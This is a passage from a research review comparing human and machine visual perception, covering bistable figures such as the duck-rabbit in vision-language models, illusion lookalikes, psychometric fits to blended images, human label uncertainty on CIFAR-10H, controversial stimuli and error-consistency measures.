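At the usual angle, all five LLaVA models favoured the duck, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more likely. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 anagrams also had a clear angle at which the answer reversed. Later analyses that used this angle excluded the remaining anagrams. Pictures of a separate duck and rabbit side by side produced no reversal, so the effect did not come from rotation alone.

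They also moved a small red circle across the duck-rabbit. In the LLaVA models, a circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely. This roughly matches where people look when they report each animal. Two of the other four models, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, did not clearly follow the pattern. The LLaVA models all use the same CLIP image encoder, and other researchers have shown that red circles direct CLIP towards part of an image, so the result may reflect that encoder more than multimodal models in general.

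Verbal hints also changed how the models read the figures. Both "It starts with 'r'" and "It's Easter", a cue that influences people too, made "rabbit" more likely. Hints about the first letter usually had a stronger effect than hints about meaning, though both kinds had little effect on SmolVLM.

Hints had much less effect when the picture contained only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to 23–43% on the anagrams, but to only 3–5% on these controls. When the picture showed only a rabbit, "It starts with 'd'" mostly produced animals other than ducks, such as deer, dogs and donkeys.

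### One animal or two

People see one reading of a bistable figure at a time. To test whether models also give one reading at a time, Takatsuki and colleagues traced the most probable completions of each answer and counted the animals each named. Near the angle where the answer reversed, answers naming more than one animal received about 10% of the probability in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3% or less in the other LLaVA models. Such answers received at least 98% for pictures of a separate duck and rabbit, so the models could list two animals when two were present.

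The models also treated the duck-rabbit as one object. When asked how many objects were in the image, the LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of 88–99% for the duck-rabbit and the anagrams, and "2" a probability of 87–99% for the two-animal pictures.

The raven-bear image was an exception. It is a figure-ground image, where one animal's shape forms the background of the other, so the two are easier to treat as separate objects. Three of the five models often named both animals, and these three were also the least likely to count a single object.

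| Model | Probability of answering "1" | Probability of naming both animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna | 60% | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | 94% | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT | 84% | 0% |

Results from five models on one picture suggest that a model names one animal because it treats the drawing as one object, but they are too limited to establish a general rule. Adding "There are two animals" to the question raised the probability of naming more than one animal to 37–56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but had little effect on Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM or IDEFICS2.

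Models' answers about bistable figures are only loosely comparable to human perception. A person who knows the duck-rabbit can list both animals while seeing only one at a time. A model that lists only one may not have identified the other, or it may have information about both and leave one out. Its answer doesn't show which happened, so the researchers also examined its internal processing.

### How the answer forms inside a model

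LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches, and each patch enters the language model as an image token, much as a word does. Takatsuki and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a token's internal state into word probabilities. Some patches of the duck-rabbit produced bird words and others produced rabbit words. When they removed the information in the patches for one animal, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to zero. This shows that both readings were present in the model and could influence its answer.

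Rotation and the red circle changed how many patches favoured each animal, and the final answer broadly followed this balance. Hints, by contrast, worked mostly through information that passed from their words to the position where the model produces its answer. The researchers had expected hints to change which image tokens the model used when choosing its answer, but in a direct test this accounted for only about 3% of the effect. A hint therefore seems to affect which word the model chooses more than how it uses the picture. Similarly, a person told that the answer starts with "r" might say "rabbit" while still seeing a duck.

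To test the link with counting, the researchers ran a model on a picture of two animals and copied the internal state of its image tokens, one at a time, into the model's run on a bistable image. For a few tokens, this made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". Counting and naming a single animal therefore depend partly on the same information. But in Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT, some tokens affected "and" without affecting the count, so counting only partly explains why models name a single animal.

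*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) looked for both readings at an earlier stage, the image encoder of LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna. Agate used unambiguous pictures and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down internal activity into separate features, to find 15 features for each reading. Features for both readings were active in 50 of 69 bistable images, including all 12 duck-rabbits.

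The overall figure of 72% is less impressive than it seems, because Agate counted a reading as active if its features exceeded their median level in pictures that showed only the other reading. By this standard, up to half of ordinary rabbit pictures would also count as activating the duck features. The result for the duck-rabbits is harder to attribute to chance, although many of these images are probably versions of the same drawing.

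Agate also compared neutral and forced-choice questions. Asked what was in a picture of a Necker cube, the model described a drawing of a cube in all 40 attempts and never mentioned a viewpoint. Asked whether the cube was seen from above or below, it split its answers almost evenly. On ten images where the model had almost never given either reading, it always gave one when forced to choose. LLaVA's image encoder does not receive the question, so these differences must arise later, in the language model. The labels Panagopoulou and colleagues supplied can likewise produce a preference that would not appear in a free description.

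Strengthening the rabbit features in the encoder made the model name a rabbit in a third of the duck-rabbits. The same technique never produced "young" or "old" for the drawing of the woman, although it changed how the model described her hair and hat. Agate concludes that the language model makes the final choice between readings. The results fit this view, but failing to change an answer in one way does not prove that the encoder has no influence on it.

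### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models cannot fully explain why Panagopoulou and colleagues reached a different verdict from Takatsuki and colleagues, because both studies included LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Both groups also agree that rotation and wording matter and that models usually report one reading. They differ mainly in what they count as human-like.

Panagopoulou and colleagues asked whether models favour the same readings as people. Takatsuki and colleagues asked whether a change that shifts people's answers also shifts a model's in the same direction. A model can pass the second test and fail the first. If a person switches from "duck" to "rabbit" when the picture has turned 20 degrees and a model switches after 2, both respond to rotation in the same way, but they disagree at every angle in between. Takatsuki and colleagues aligned the anagrams by each model's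 own switching angle before averaging, which removes such differences in switching angle.

The results also depend on the choice of figures. Rubin's vase, which provided the best evidence against the models, is a figure-ground image like the raven-bear, for which Takatsuki and colleagues found weaker similarities. Neither study collected human answers to the rotated images it gave the models, so researchers cannot directly compare the angles at which people and models switch.

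### Rebuilding the picture under either label

Jaini and colleagues tested three image generators on bistable images: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse, which fills in masked parts of a picture. They asked each generator to reconstruct the duck-rabbit as "an image of a duck" and as "an image of a rabbit". They counted a generator as understanding the illusion if it produced a recognisable animal in the position and pose that people see. All three drew a duck facing left and a rabbit facing right, which met this criterion. The generators also succeeded with pictures in which people see something that isn't there, such as a face in a rock.

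This test shows that the generators can match each reading to the right parts of the drawing. It doesn't show which reading they would choose, because the caption supplied it. The test was informal, with four pictures and no score, and it included no captions for animals that people don't see in the drawing. Muse passed, although its accuracy was about chance when the researchers used it to classify undistorted images. Passing the test may therefore reveal little about how well a generator recognises objects.

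### Memorised illusions

The duck-rabbit is well over a century old, and models have probably seen it many times in training, along with explanations of what people see in it. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested whether models actually examine such pictures. For each of ten famous figures, Ullman made a similar picture without the illusion. In place of the duck-rabbit, he used an ordinary duck, with the question "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?"

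GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini usually recognised the real illusions, but they also described most of the lookalikes as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they described nearly all the lookalikes that way. Ullman used only one set of pictures and no human participants, though most people would easily identify a lookalike such as an ordinary duck.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, ran a more controlled version with 52 people. In one of their illusions, two red circles are the same size, but the black circles around one make it look bigger. In the fake version, that circle really is bigger. They asked which circle looked bigger and which was bigger.

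On the real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time and Claude 3.5 61%, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then tested each model on the fake versions of the illusions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o got both questions right on only 14% of these and Claude on none, while the typical human answer was correct on all the fakes. The models usually said that the circles were the same size, which is the well-known explanation of the real illusion.

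Memory may not account for all of these errors. When the researchers removed the surrounding circles, GPT-4o made this mistake about half as often, but Claude still made it on 88% of the pictures. Claude may have been poor at comparing abstract shapes, or inclined to call them equal.

Using new images reduces the problem of memorisation, because a model cannot have memorised their descriptions. With the visual anagrams, a model also cannot use the classic duck-rabbit to predict the angle at which a particular drawing will switch from one reading to the other. However, a model rather than a group of people checked that each anagram could be read both ways, so some may look less ambiguous to people.

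*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the closest test of recent models. It tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some pictures were standard versions, some reversed the part of the drawing that causes the illusion, and others left that part out. The reversed versions would expose a model whose answer is always that the top line looks longer, because the illusion should now make the bottom line look longer.

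Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked about the physical facts, but it usually did when asked how things looked, even after Watanabe had told it the truth. With thinking enabled, it followed the drawing in 16 of the 25 illusions. However, both models also gave the illusory answer to some pictures that contained no illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. People see no triangle when the notches are turned outwards, but the models reported one at least 90% of the time.

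Recognising a famous figure can therefore still determine a model's answer, even in models from late 2026. Using new drawings doesn't rule out every use of memory. As Watanabe points out, a model may have learned how people describe the appearance of such figures in general, and may apply this to drawings it has never seen.

### Probabilities, percepts and switching

When a model gives "duck" a probability of 60%, the number describes its next word, not how often it sees a duck. That probability depends on the question, the available labels and how common the words are, and it may hide uncertainty about the picture. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that models often answer ambiguous images confidently, so asking the same question repeatedly makes them look more certain than they should be. The paper's method instead makes small changes to the image and measures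 how much the meaning of the answers varies.

None of these experiments captures how people switch between readings of an unchanged picture. The models in these studies process the image once, and asking them again only produces another answer from the same information. Panagopoulou and colleagues used slight changes to the picture as a rough substitute for time passing. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing models that can zoom in on or crop an image, since such models gather new visual information while processing it. They also propose rotating an image clockwise and then anticlockwise. What people have just seen can influence what they see next, so a model that resembled them in this respect might switch readings at a different angle in each direction.

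The models in the bistable-image studies are also small, with at most about 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Watanabe tested much newer models but left out figures with no single correct answer. It is therefore unclear whether the results for bistable images apply to the strongest models of 2026.

The human data are equally limited because these studies compare models with group averages or findings from earlier experiments, not with individual people who answered repeatedly on the same images. Such answers are needed to tell whether a model differs from a given person more than people differ from each other. Computer-generated blends of a duck and a rabbit, as in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), make these answers easier to collect because the mixture can change in small, measured steps.

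## Images between two categories and images that divide people

A series of blended images that changes gradually from a duck to a rabbit avoids the problem kappa has with images that divide people evenly, because it also includes some images that most people see as a duck and others that most see as a rabbit.

Let α be the rabbit's share of the mixture, so that 0 is a pure duck and 1 a pure rabbit. The experimenter records how often an observer answers "rabbit" at several values of α, and fits an S-shaped psychometric function:

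share of "rabbit" answers = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the mixture at which the observer gives each answer half the time. β controls how steep the curve is. λ allows for slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which keep the curve from reaching 0% or 100%.

Each observer's bias is PSE − 0.5, so an observer with a negative bias leans towards "rabbit". Their sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the PSE, which equals (1 − 2λ)β/4.

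For example, take a person with a PSE of 0.48 and a slope of 6, and a model with a PSE of 0.40 and a slope of 9. If neither makes slips, they answer "rabbit" this often:

| Rabbit's share of the mixture (α) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1% | 13% | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| Model | 3% | 50% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The person's bias is −0.02 and the model's is −0.10. Near the PSE, raising α by 0.01 adds about 6 percentage points to the person's "rabbit" answers and 9 to the model's. They agree on clear ducks and clear rabbits but differ most near α = 0.45, where the person answers "rabbit" 33% of the time and the model 86%.

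Two observers with different PSEs draw the boundary in different places. A shallow slope is harder to interpret, because it could come from inattention, noisy perception or differences between pictures with the same α. Pooling people's answers before fitting the curve also makes the slope shallower, because steep curves with different PSEs average to a shallow one, so researchers need to fit a separate curve to each person's answers.

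### Blends of a duck and a rabbit

In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues applied this method to images from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from CLIP's numerical encoding of a caption. They encoded "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed the two encodings using a weight α of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. They also used six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the caption. They generated ten images for each combination, 300 in total.

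Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, classified the same pictures. Another 20 people and the same classifiers then did the task with blends of an elephant and a rabbit. The table gives the range of average results across the six guidance settings.

| | People | Classifiers |
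|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit bias | −0.03 to −0.01 | −0.14 to −0.04 |
| Duck-rabbit slope | 3.9 to 6.8 | 3.2 to 9.2 |
| Elephant-rabbit bias | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Elephant-rabbit slope | 4.6 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 8.8 |

On the duck-rabbit blends, people switched answers close to the midpoint, while the classifiers leaned clearly towards "rabbit". Seven of the eight classifiers also had steeper slopes than people at every guidance setting. The eighth, AlexNet, had a much shallower slope than people at the two highest settings. CORnet-S, which imitates the primate visual system, was no closer to people than the others.

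The second pair of animals gave weaker results. The classifiers' biases were smaller, and AlexNet's was towards "elephant". Hu and colleagues report that the classifiers were again generally more sensitive than people, but all eight had steeper slopes than people at only two of the six guidance settings. At the highest setting, five had shallower slopes.

The classifiers leaned towards "rabbit" even though they could recognise the generated ducks. On 120 pictures made from the unmixed captions, seven classifiers made no errors and AlexNet made one. The available labels may have contributed to the lean. ImageNet has no general label for ducks, so the team used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", along with three labels for rabbits and hares. A blend that resembles some other kind of duck might get a low probability for both duck labels.

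### What the midpoint and the simulated participants mean

An α of 0.5 is halfway between two captions in CLIP's numerical space, but the picture may not look halfway between the two animals. A bias of −0.02 therefore doesn't show that people are nearly neutral. The gap between people and classifiers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the experimenter puts the zero. Its size is still hard to interpret, since a step of 0.06 in α could be a large or a small visual change. The slopes are harder to compare because people and classifiers switch answers at different values of α, where the pictures may be changing at different rates.

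Blended digits also show that a computer's label for a mixture may not match what people see. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people about digits that a generative network had made by mixing two others. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Their most common label differed from the dataset's label on about 33% of the blends, compared with 3% of ordinary handwritten digits. Some of the disagreement on blends may be due to chance, because the dataset's creators drew each label at random from a network's probabilities.

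Hu and colleagues also had to turn the classifiers' probabilities into choices. If a classifier gave "rabbit" a probability of 70%, a simulated participant had a 70% chance of answering "rabbit". They simulated 19 participants per classifier to match the 19 people, fitted a curve to each simulated participant's answers and averaged the results.

These simulated participants are all the same network with different random draws, so they vary only because of those draws, whereas 19 people may each place the boundary differently.

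The draws also make the slope depend on the network's confidence. Halving the log-odds of "rabbit" against "duck" lowers a probability of 90% to 75%, which would flatten the curve even though the network would still favour "rabbit" on the same pictures. Classifiers are often overconfident, so their steep slopes don't necessarily mean that they distinguish the animals more sharply than people do. If the simulated participants had always given the more probable answer, the slopes would probably have been even steeper.

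The published confidence intervals for the slopes can't be used to resolve this either, because many of them exclude their own estimates. At a guidance scale of 7.5, for example, people's estimated slope is 6.37, but its interval runs from 4.38 to 5.90. The difference in bias on the duck-rabbit blends is therefore the study's most reliable result.

### Photographs that people label differently

People also disagree about ordinary photographs, especially small, blurry ones. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Chang Ortega and colleagues also used. To build it, 2,571 people online each sorted 200 photographs, only 32 by 32 pixels in size, into ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The 511,400 answers come to about 51 per photograph, enough to estimate how people's answers split across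 the categories.

A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the labels people chose. For each image, the cross-entropy is:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people who chose the label) × ln(model's probability for the label)

The sum runs over all the labels, and a lower score is better. If 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog, three models might score as follows:

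| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.67 |
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 0.69 |
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 1.85 |

The first and last models both favour "cat", so accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. Even a perfect match scores 0.67 here, because that is the entropy of the human answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Some researchers subtract the entropy to get the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

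Peterson and colleagues compared several ways of training networks. The table shows the cross-entropy of two of them with people's answers.

| Training | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single labels | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Further training on single labels | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Further training on the average human answers for each category | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Further training on the human answers for each image | 0.34 | 0.28 |

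A network trained on category averages can learn how often people call cats dogs, but not which cats they call dogs. The further improvement in the last row suggests that the networks also learned something about individual pictures. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports the average entropy of people's answers, which implies that the best possible score on the whole dataset is about 0.17. Chang Ortega and colleagues compared their energy-based models with a human reference of 0.55, the cross-entropy between separate groups of people. Networks have scored 0.28, so models can do better than that reference.

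### Predicting which images divide people

A low cross-entropy doesn't show that a model distinguishes the images that divide people from those that don't. Suppose everyone labels 80 of 100 pictures "cat", and people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the other 20, so one answer in ten is "dog". A model that gives "dog" a probability of 10% on every picture matches this average but treats disputed and undisputed pictures alike. Its cross-entropy is 0.33. A model that always gives "dog" 1% scores 0.47, so being less confident about every picture lowers the score considerably. A model that matched people on every picture would score 0.14.

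A more direct test is to correlate the entropy of the human answers with the entropy of the model's probabilities across images. A model that is equally unsure about every image gets no credit. Three recent papers report such correlations. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, used CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H images to cover the range from agreement to strong disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi tested eight networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, in which up to ten people named the emotion in each face.

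| Paper | Images | Trained on single labels | Trained on human answer distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Singh, Tiwari and colleagues | Selected CIFAR-10H images | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | 0.24–0.35 | Not tested |
| Singh and Pakrashi | FER+ | 0.42–0.55 | Not tested |

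Networks trained on single labels are only slightly more likely to be unsure about photographs that divide people than about other photographs. Training on the full spread of people's answers helps, and it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In the experiment by Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, accuracy stayed at about 78%. On a third dataset, CIFAR-N, Mendes and colleagues found almost no correlation between human and network uncertainty. CIFAR-N had only four to six answers per image, which makes the entropy of people's answers hard to estimate, but ImageNet-16H had equally few.

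The highest correlation a model could reach is also below 1. On most CIFAR-10H images where people disagreed, only a few chose a label other than the most common one, and some of those answers were probably slips. Correlating the entropies from two separate groups of people would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

Singh and Pakrashi also found that all eight networks agreed on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people. But they counted an image as dividing people if even one annotator dissented. If each annotator had a 1% chance of a slip, about 40% of clear images would count as divided after 51 answers. The 78% figure therefore overstates how often the networks miss real ambiguity. The networks' confidence was still a poor guide to human disagreement. Keeping only the images on which their average confidence exceeded 95% lowered the average entropy of people's answers only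 from 0.075 to 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer multimodal models also have difficulty matching the spread of human answers to images. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares two versions of a task in which people and models judge whether a statement follows from evidence, which is a text in one version and a picture in the other. Every model matched the distribution of human answers less closely in the picture version.

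### Images that make models disagree

Photographs that divide people often don't help researchers distinguish between models, because the models tend to give the same answer. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore created images on which two models confidently disagree. Whatever a person answers, at least one model must have predicted it wrongly, so the experimenter doesn't need a correct label.

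To make an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, their method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a score. The score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability for 7
- 1 minus A's probability for 3
- B's probability for 3
- 1 minus B's probability for 7

If model A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05, and model B gives 7 a probability of 0.1 and 3 a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues used images that scored at least 0.75. They first adjusted each model's probabilities to reduce overconfidence. The same adjustment would have made the slopes in the duck-rabbit study easier to interpret.

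In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 of these images, made using nine digit-recognition models, and 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present. The second experiment used seven models that classify small photographs, and two groups of 30 people. Each person saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

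A generative classifier predicted people's ratings best on digits, and a joint energy-based model did best on photographs. This gives limited support to the idea that generative training makes models more human-like. On the controversial photographs alone, the energy-based model was not significantly better than networks trained to resist small misleading changes. On ordinary digits and photographs, some purely discriminative models predicted people's ratings better. In both experiments, the average ratings of other people predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

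Many of the images made from pairs of discriminative models looked meaningless to people. This shows that the models respond to patterns people don't recognise, but it is weaker evidence of where people and models draw the line between two categories. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of an image generator. The search produced 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, for instance about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each picture received ten answers.

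Each classifier matched people's answers on 49–51% of the pictures made to test it, whereas the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85–87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers tested on each picture gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so each human answer matched exactly one classifier. It is still informative that all four did equally badly. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 85% and the others would have averaged less than 50%.

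Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average, these classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence that robust classifiers draw category boundaries in different places from people.

Golan and colleagues also suggest training several copies of the same network and treating each as an individual. Researchers could then compare variation between copies with variation between people. The copies would resemble a group of people more closely than repeated random draws from one network would.

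### Images made to divide people

Images at a network's boundary between two categories might also divide people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested this with handwritten digits. They generated images to push either one classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits or two classifiers towards different digits. A diffusion model kept the images looking like handwriting.

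Of the 400 people recruited, 154 were excluded for failing attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. On about 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers named one or both of the two intended digits.

It is less clear how many of these images really divide people. An image counted as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. Each image received only about six answers, so a single dissenting answer could meet the 10% requirement. A later study of facial expressions, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), collected about 13 answers per image from 66 people judging 1,678 synthetic faces.

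The digits were more useful for training. The entropy of one network, VGG, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers before it was trained on those answers. After training, the correlation was 0.74 on images held back from training. Networks can therefore learn which images divide people, at least for digits.

Wei and colleagues then trained a separate version of the network for each participant. This improved predictions of that person's answers by about 5 percentage points over the version trained on the whole group, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was largest on the images that divided people most. People therefore differ in consistent ways, although some of the gain could come from habits, such as answering "1" when unsure, rather than from differences in what people see.

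In a final experiment with 18 people, the researchers tried to use these differences to make pairs of people label the same image differently. Each person first classified about 500 digits, which the researchers used to train a network for that person. For each of 18 pairs, they then made about 180 new images that the pair's two networks labelled differently, and showed them to both people.

One person chose one digit of the intended pair and the other person chose the other only about 3 percentage points more often than on the first set of images. When this happened, both people gave the answers predicted for them about 12 percentage points more often than before. The personal networks had learned something about how two people differ, but they were much better at predicting who would give which answer than at making people disagree.

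## What shared and divergent errors show about representations

Researchers compare errors to infer how people and networks recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) distinguish a decision rule, which fixes the answer to each input, from a strategy, which is how an observer reaches that answer. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort sort any list of numbers into the same order by different steps. Two observers can likewise make the same errors for different reasons, so similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but do not prove one.

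On their account, an error consistency (κ) of zero implies that two observers use different strategies, but this follows only if both receive the same input and answer without noise. If a person sees a set of pictures twice and has a 50% chance of recognising each picture each time, κ between the two rounds of answers will be about zero, although the same brain produced both.

| Result | Possible cause other than strategy | How to check |
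|---|---|---|
| High κ | Wrong labels | Ask people to relabel the images |
| High κ | Too little information in some images | Test whether anyone can recognise them |
| High κ | The same habits when guessing | Compare the wrong answers |
| High κ | Similar training data | Train networks on different data |
| Low κ | Unequal accuracy | Adjust the difficulty until accuracies are close |
| Low κ | Noise in human answers | Show the images more than once |
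| Low κ | Different input | Give both observers similar detail |

### Shared errors with an uninformative cause

*Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 6% of the images in ImageNet's validation set, which is reserved for testing, have label errors. Two observers who recognised every object would both be marked wrong on exactly those images, giving a κ of 1. If each also made unrelated errors on 10% of the other images, κ would still be 0.35, slightly higher than the κ between two people on cue-conflict images.

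Guessing can also produce high error consistency. If noise hides every object and two networks answer "bottle" for every image, both are right on the bottles and wrong on the rest, so their κ is 1 even though neither has recognised anything.

Meding and colleagues trained variants of a small network, ResNet-18, usually changing one thing at a time, such as its starting weights or the order of the training images. Error consistency (κ) between the variants was about 0.7 whatever they changed, even when they switched to a different architecture. It was also high between two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Networks can therefore share errors without training on the same photographs, though the two halves contained similar kinds of images.

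Thirteen of these networks were all correct on 48.2% of the validation images and all wrong on 14.3%. These images account for most of the agreement between them. With an average accuracy of 69%, κ would be about 0.57 even if the networks' results on the remaining 37.5% were unrelated.

Eleven very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a network that uses only small patches of the image, also tended to be right or wrong on the same images. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. Meding and colleagues call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty. Label errors explained little of it.

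When the researchers removed the "trivial" and "impossible" images, error consistency (κ) fell sharply and approached zero for many pairs of models. They concluded that these images had concealed real differences between the models.

That conclusion is plausible, but removing the images also lowers κ automatically, because the researcher chooses which to remove using results from the same models being compared. If a researcher compares three models and removes every image that all three get right or all three get wrong, one model differs from the other two on each remaining image. Only one of the three pairs can match on each image, however similar the models are.

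Meding and colleagues correctly point out that two models can still agree on the images that remain, but removing the others lowers κ substantially even with 11 models. If difficulty varied evenly from images that no model solves to images that every model solves, removing the images on which at most one model differs from the rest would lower κ from 0.33 to 0.09. A better test would use one group of models to select the images and calculate κ for another group.

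When shown one trivial and one impossible image, people picked the one that was easier for a network 81.4% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 72% to 89%. This suggests that the images people consider difficult overlap with those that are difficult for networks. It doesn't show that people and networks make the same errors, because the participants judged how hard the images were for a network and didn't have to name the objects. Someone can recognise everything in a cluttered picture and still see that a network will misclassify it.

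In a second experiment, eight people described a sample of the images. The models averaged 64% accuracy on pictures with a clear main object category and 37% on those without one. They averaged 61% when the objects were presented normally and 34% when they were presented very oddly. Some shared errors may therefore come from pictures of several things having only one label.

Meding and colleagues suggest that the impossible images might reveal how people differ from networks. Researchers would first need people's answers to these images. If people also misclassify an image, it may have a wrong label or contain too little information. If people easily recognise an image that every network gets wrong, the networks probably share a weakness that people do not have.

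### Different input to the same network

When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images, OpenCLIP's κ with people rose, even though what the network had learned stayed the same. κ therefore reflects the whole path from image to answer, not just the learned representation.

The rise in κ doesn't show that the network and the brain encode blurred pictures in the same way. Wolff and colleagues did not compare the network with brain recordings. Brain-Score, the obvious platform for that comparison, adds a grey border that shrinks the pictures, which would interfere with the blur.

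Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warned that a person and a machine looking at the "same" photograph may process different internal images. Firestone borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under practical limits. Babies, for example, seem to know that objects fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They still drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

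One of Firestone's three proposals for fairer comparisons is to give machines human limits, as the blurring experiment later did. Elsayed and colleagues had done this earlier with adversarial images, which contain small changes that are designed to make a network give the wrong answer and that people usually don't notice. When they designed the changes to fool networks whose input passed through a model of the retina, people who saw the pictures briefly were fooled too. For example, a picture of a cat altered to make the networks answer "dog" also looked like a dog to people.

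Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Networks confidently apply labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that people find meaningless. But a network has to choose from its list of labels, while a person can say "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance.

The third is to adapt the task to each observer. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops abruptly. Networks' accuracy declined only gradually on the same patches, but researchers had selected those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly too.

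Some differences remain after such adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Neither poor human eyesight nor a restricted set of answers can explain this, so Firestone treats it as a real difference in competence, at least for networks of that type.

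Researchers could also use the distinction to explain away too many differences, since anyone who keeps adding constraints until a difference disappears can always call it a difference in performance. The constraints are more convincing when they come from independent measurements, as Wolff and colleagues' contrast sensitivity filter did.

### Comparing networks with monkey brains

κ uses only the final answers, so researchers have also compared what happens inside networks and brains. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei adapt a measure from signal detection theory for this purpose. Unlike Alvarez and Konkle's decision-margin consistency, it compares internal activity on both sides. The calculation works as follows:

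1. Take two categories, such as cars and planes. For each observer, reduce the responses of its neurons or network units to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the categories.
2. Record each image's position along that direction. This is the decision variable, and a car close to the dividing point is one that the responses barely distinguish from a plane.
3. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the images of each category separately. A high correlation means that the same cars look most like planes to both.
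4. Correct for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or units into two halves, and dividing the correlation between observers by the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves.
5. Repeat for every pair of categories and average the results.

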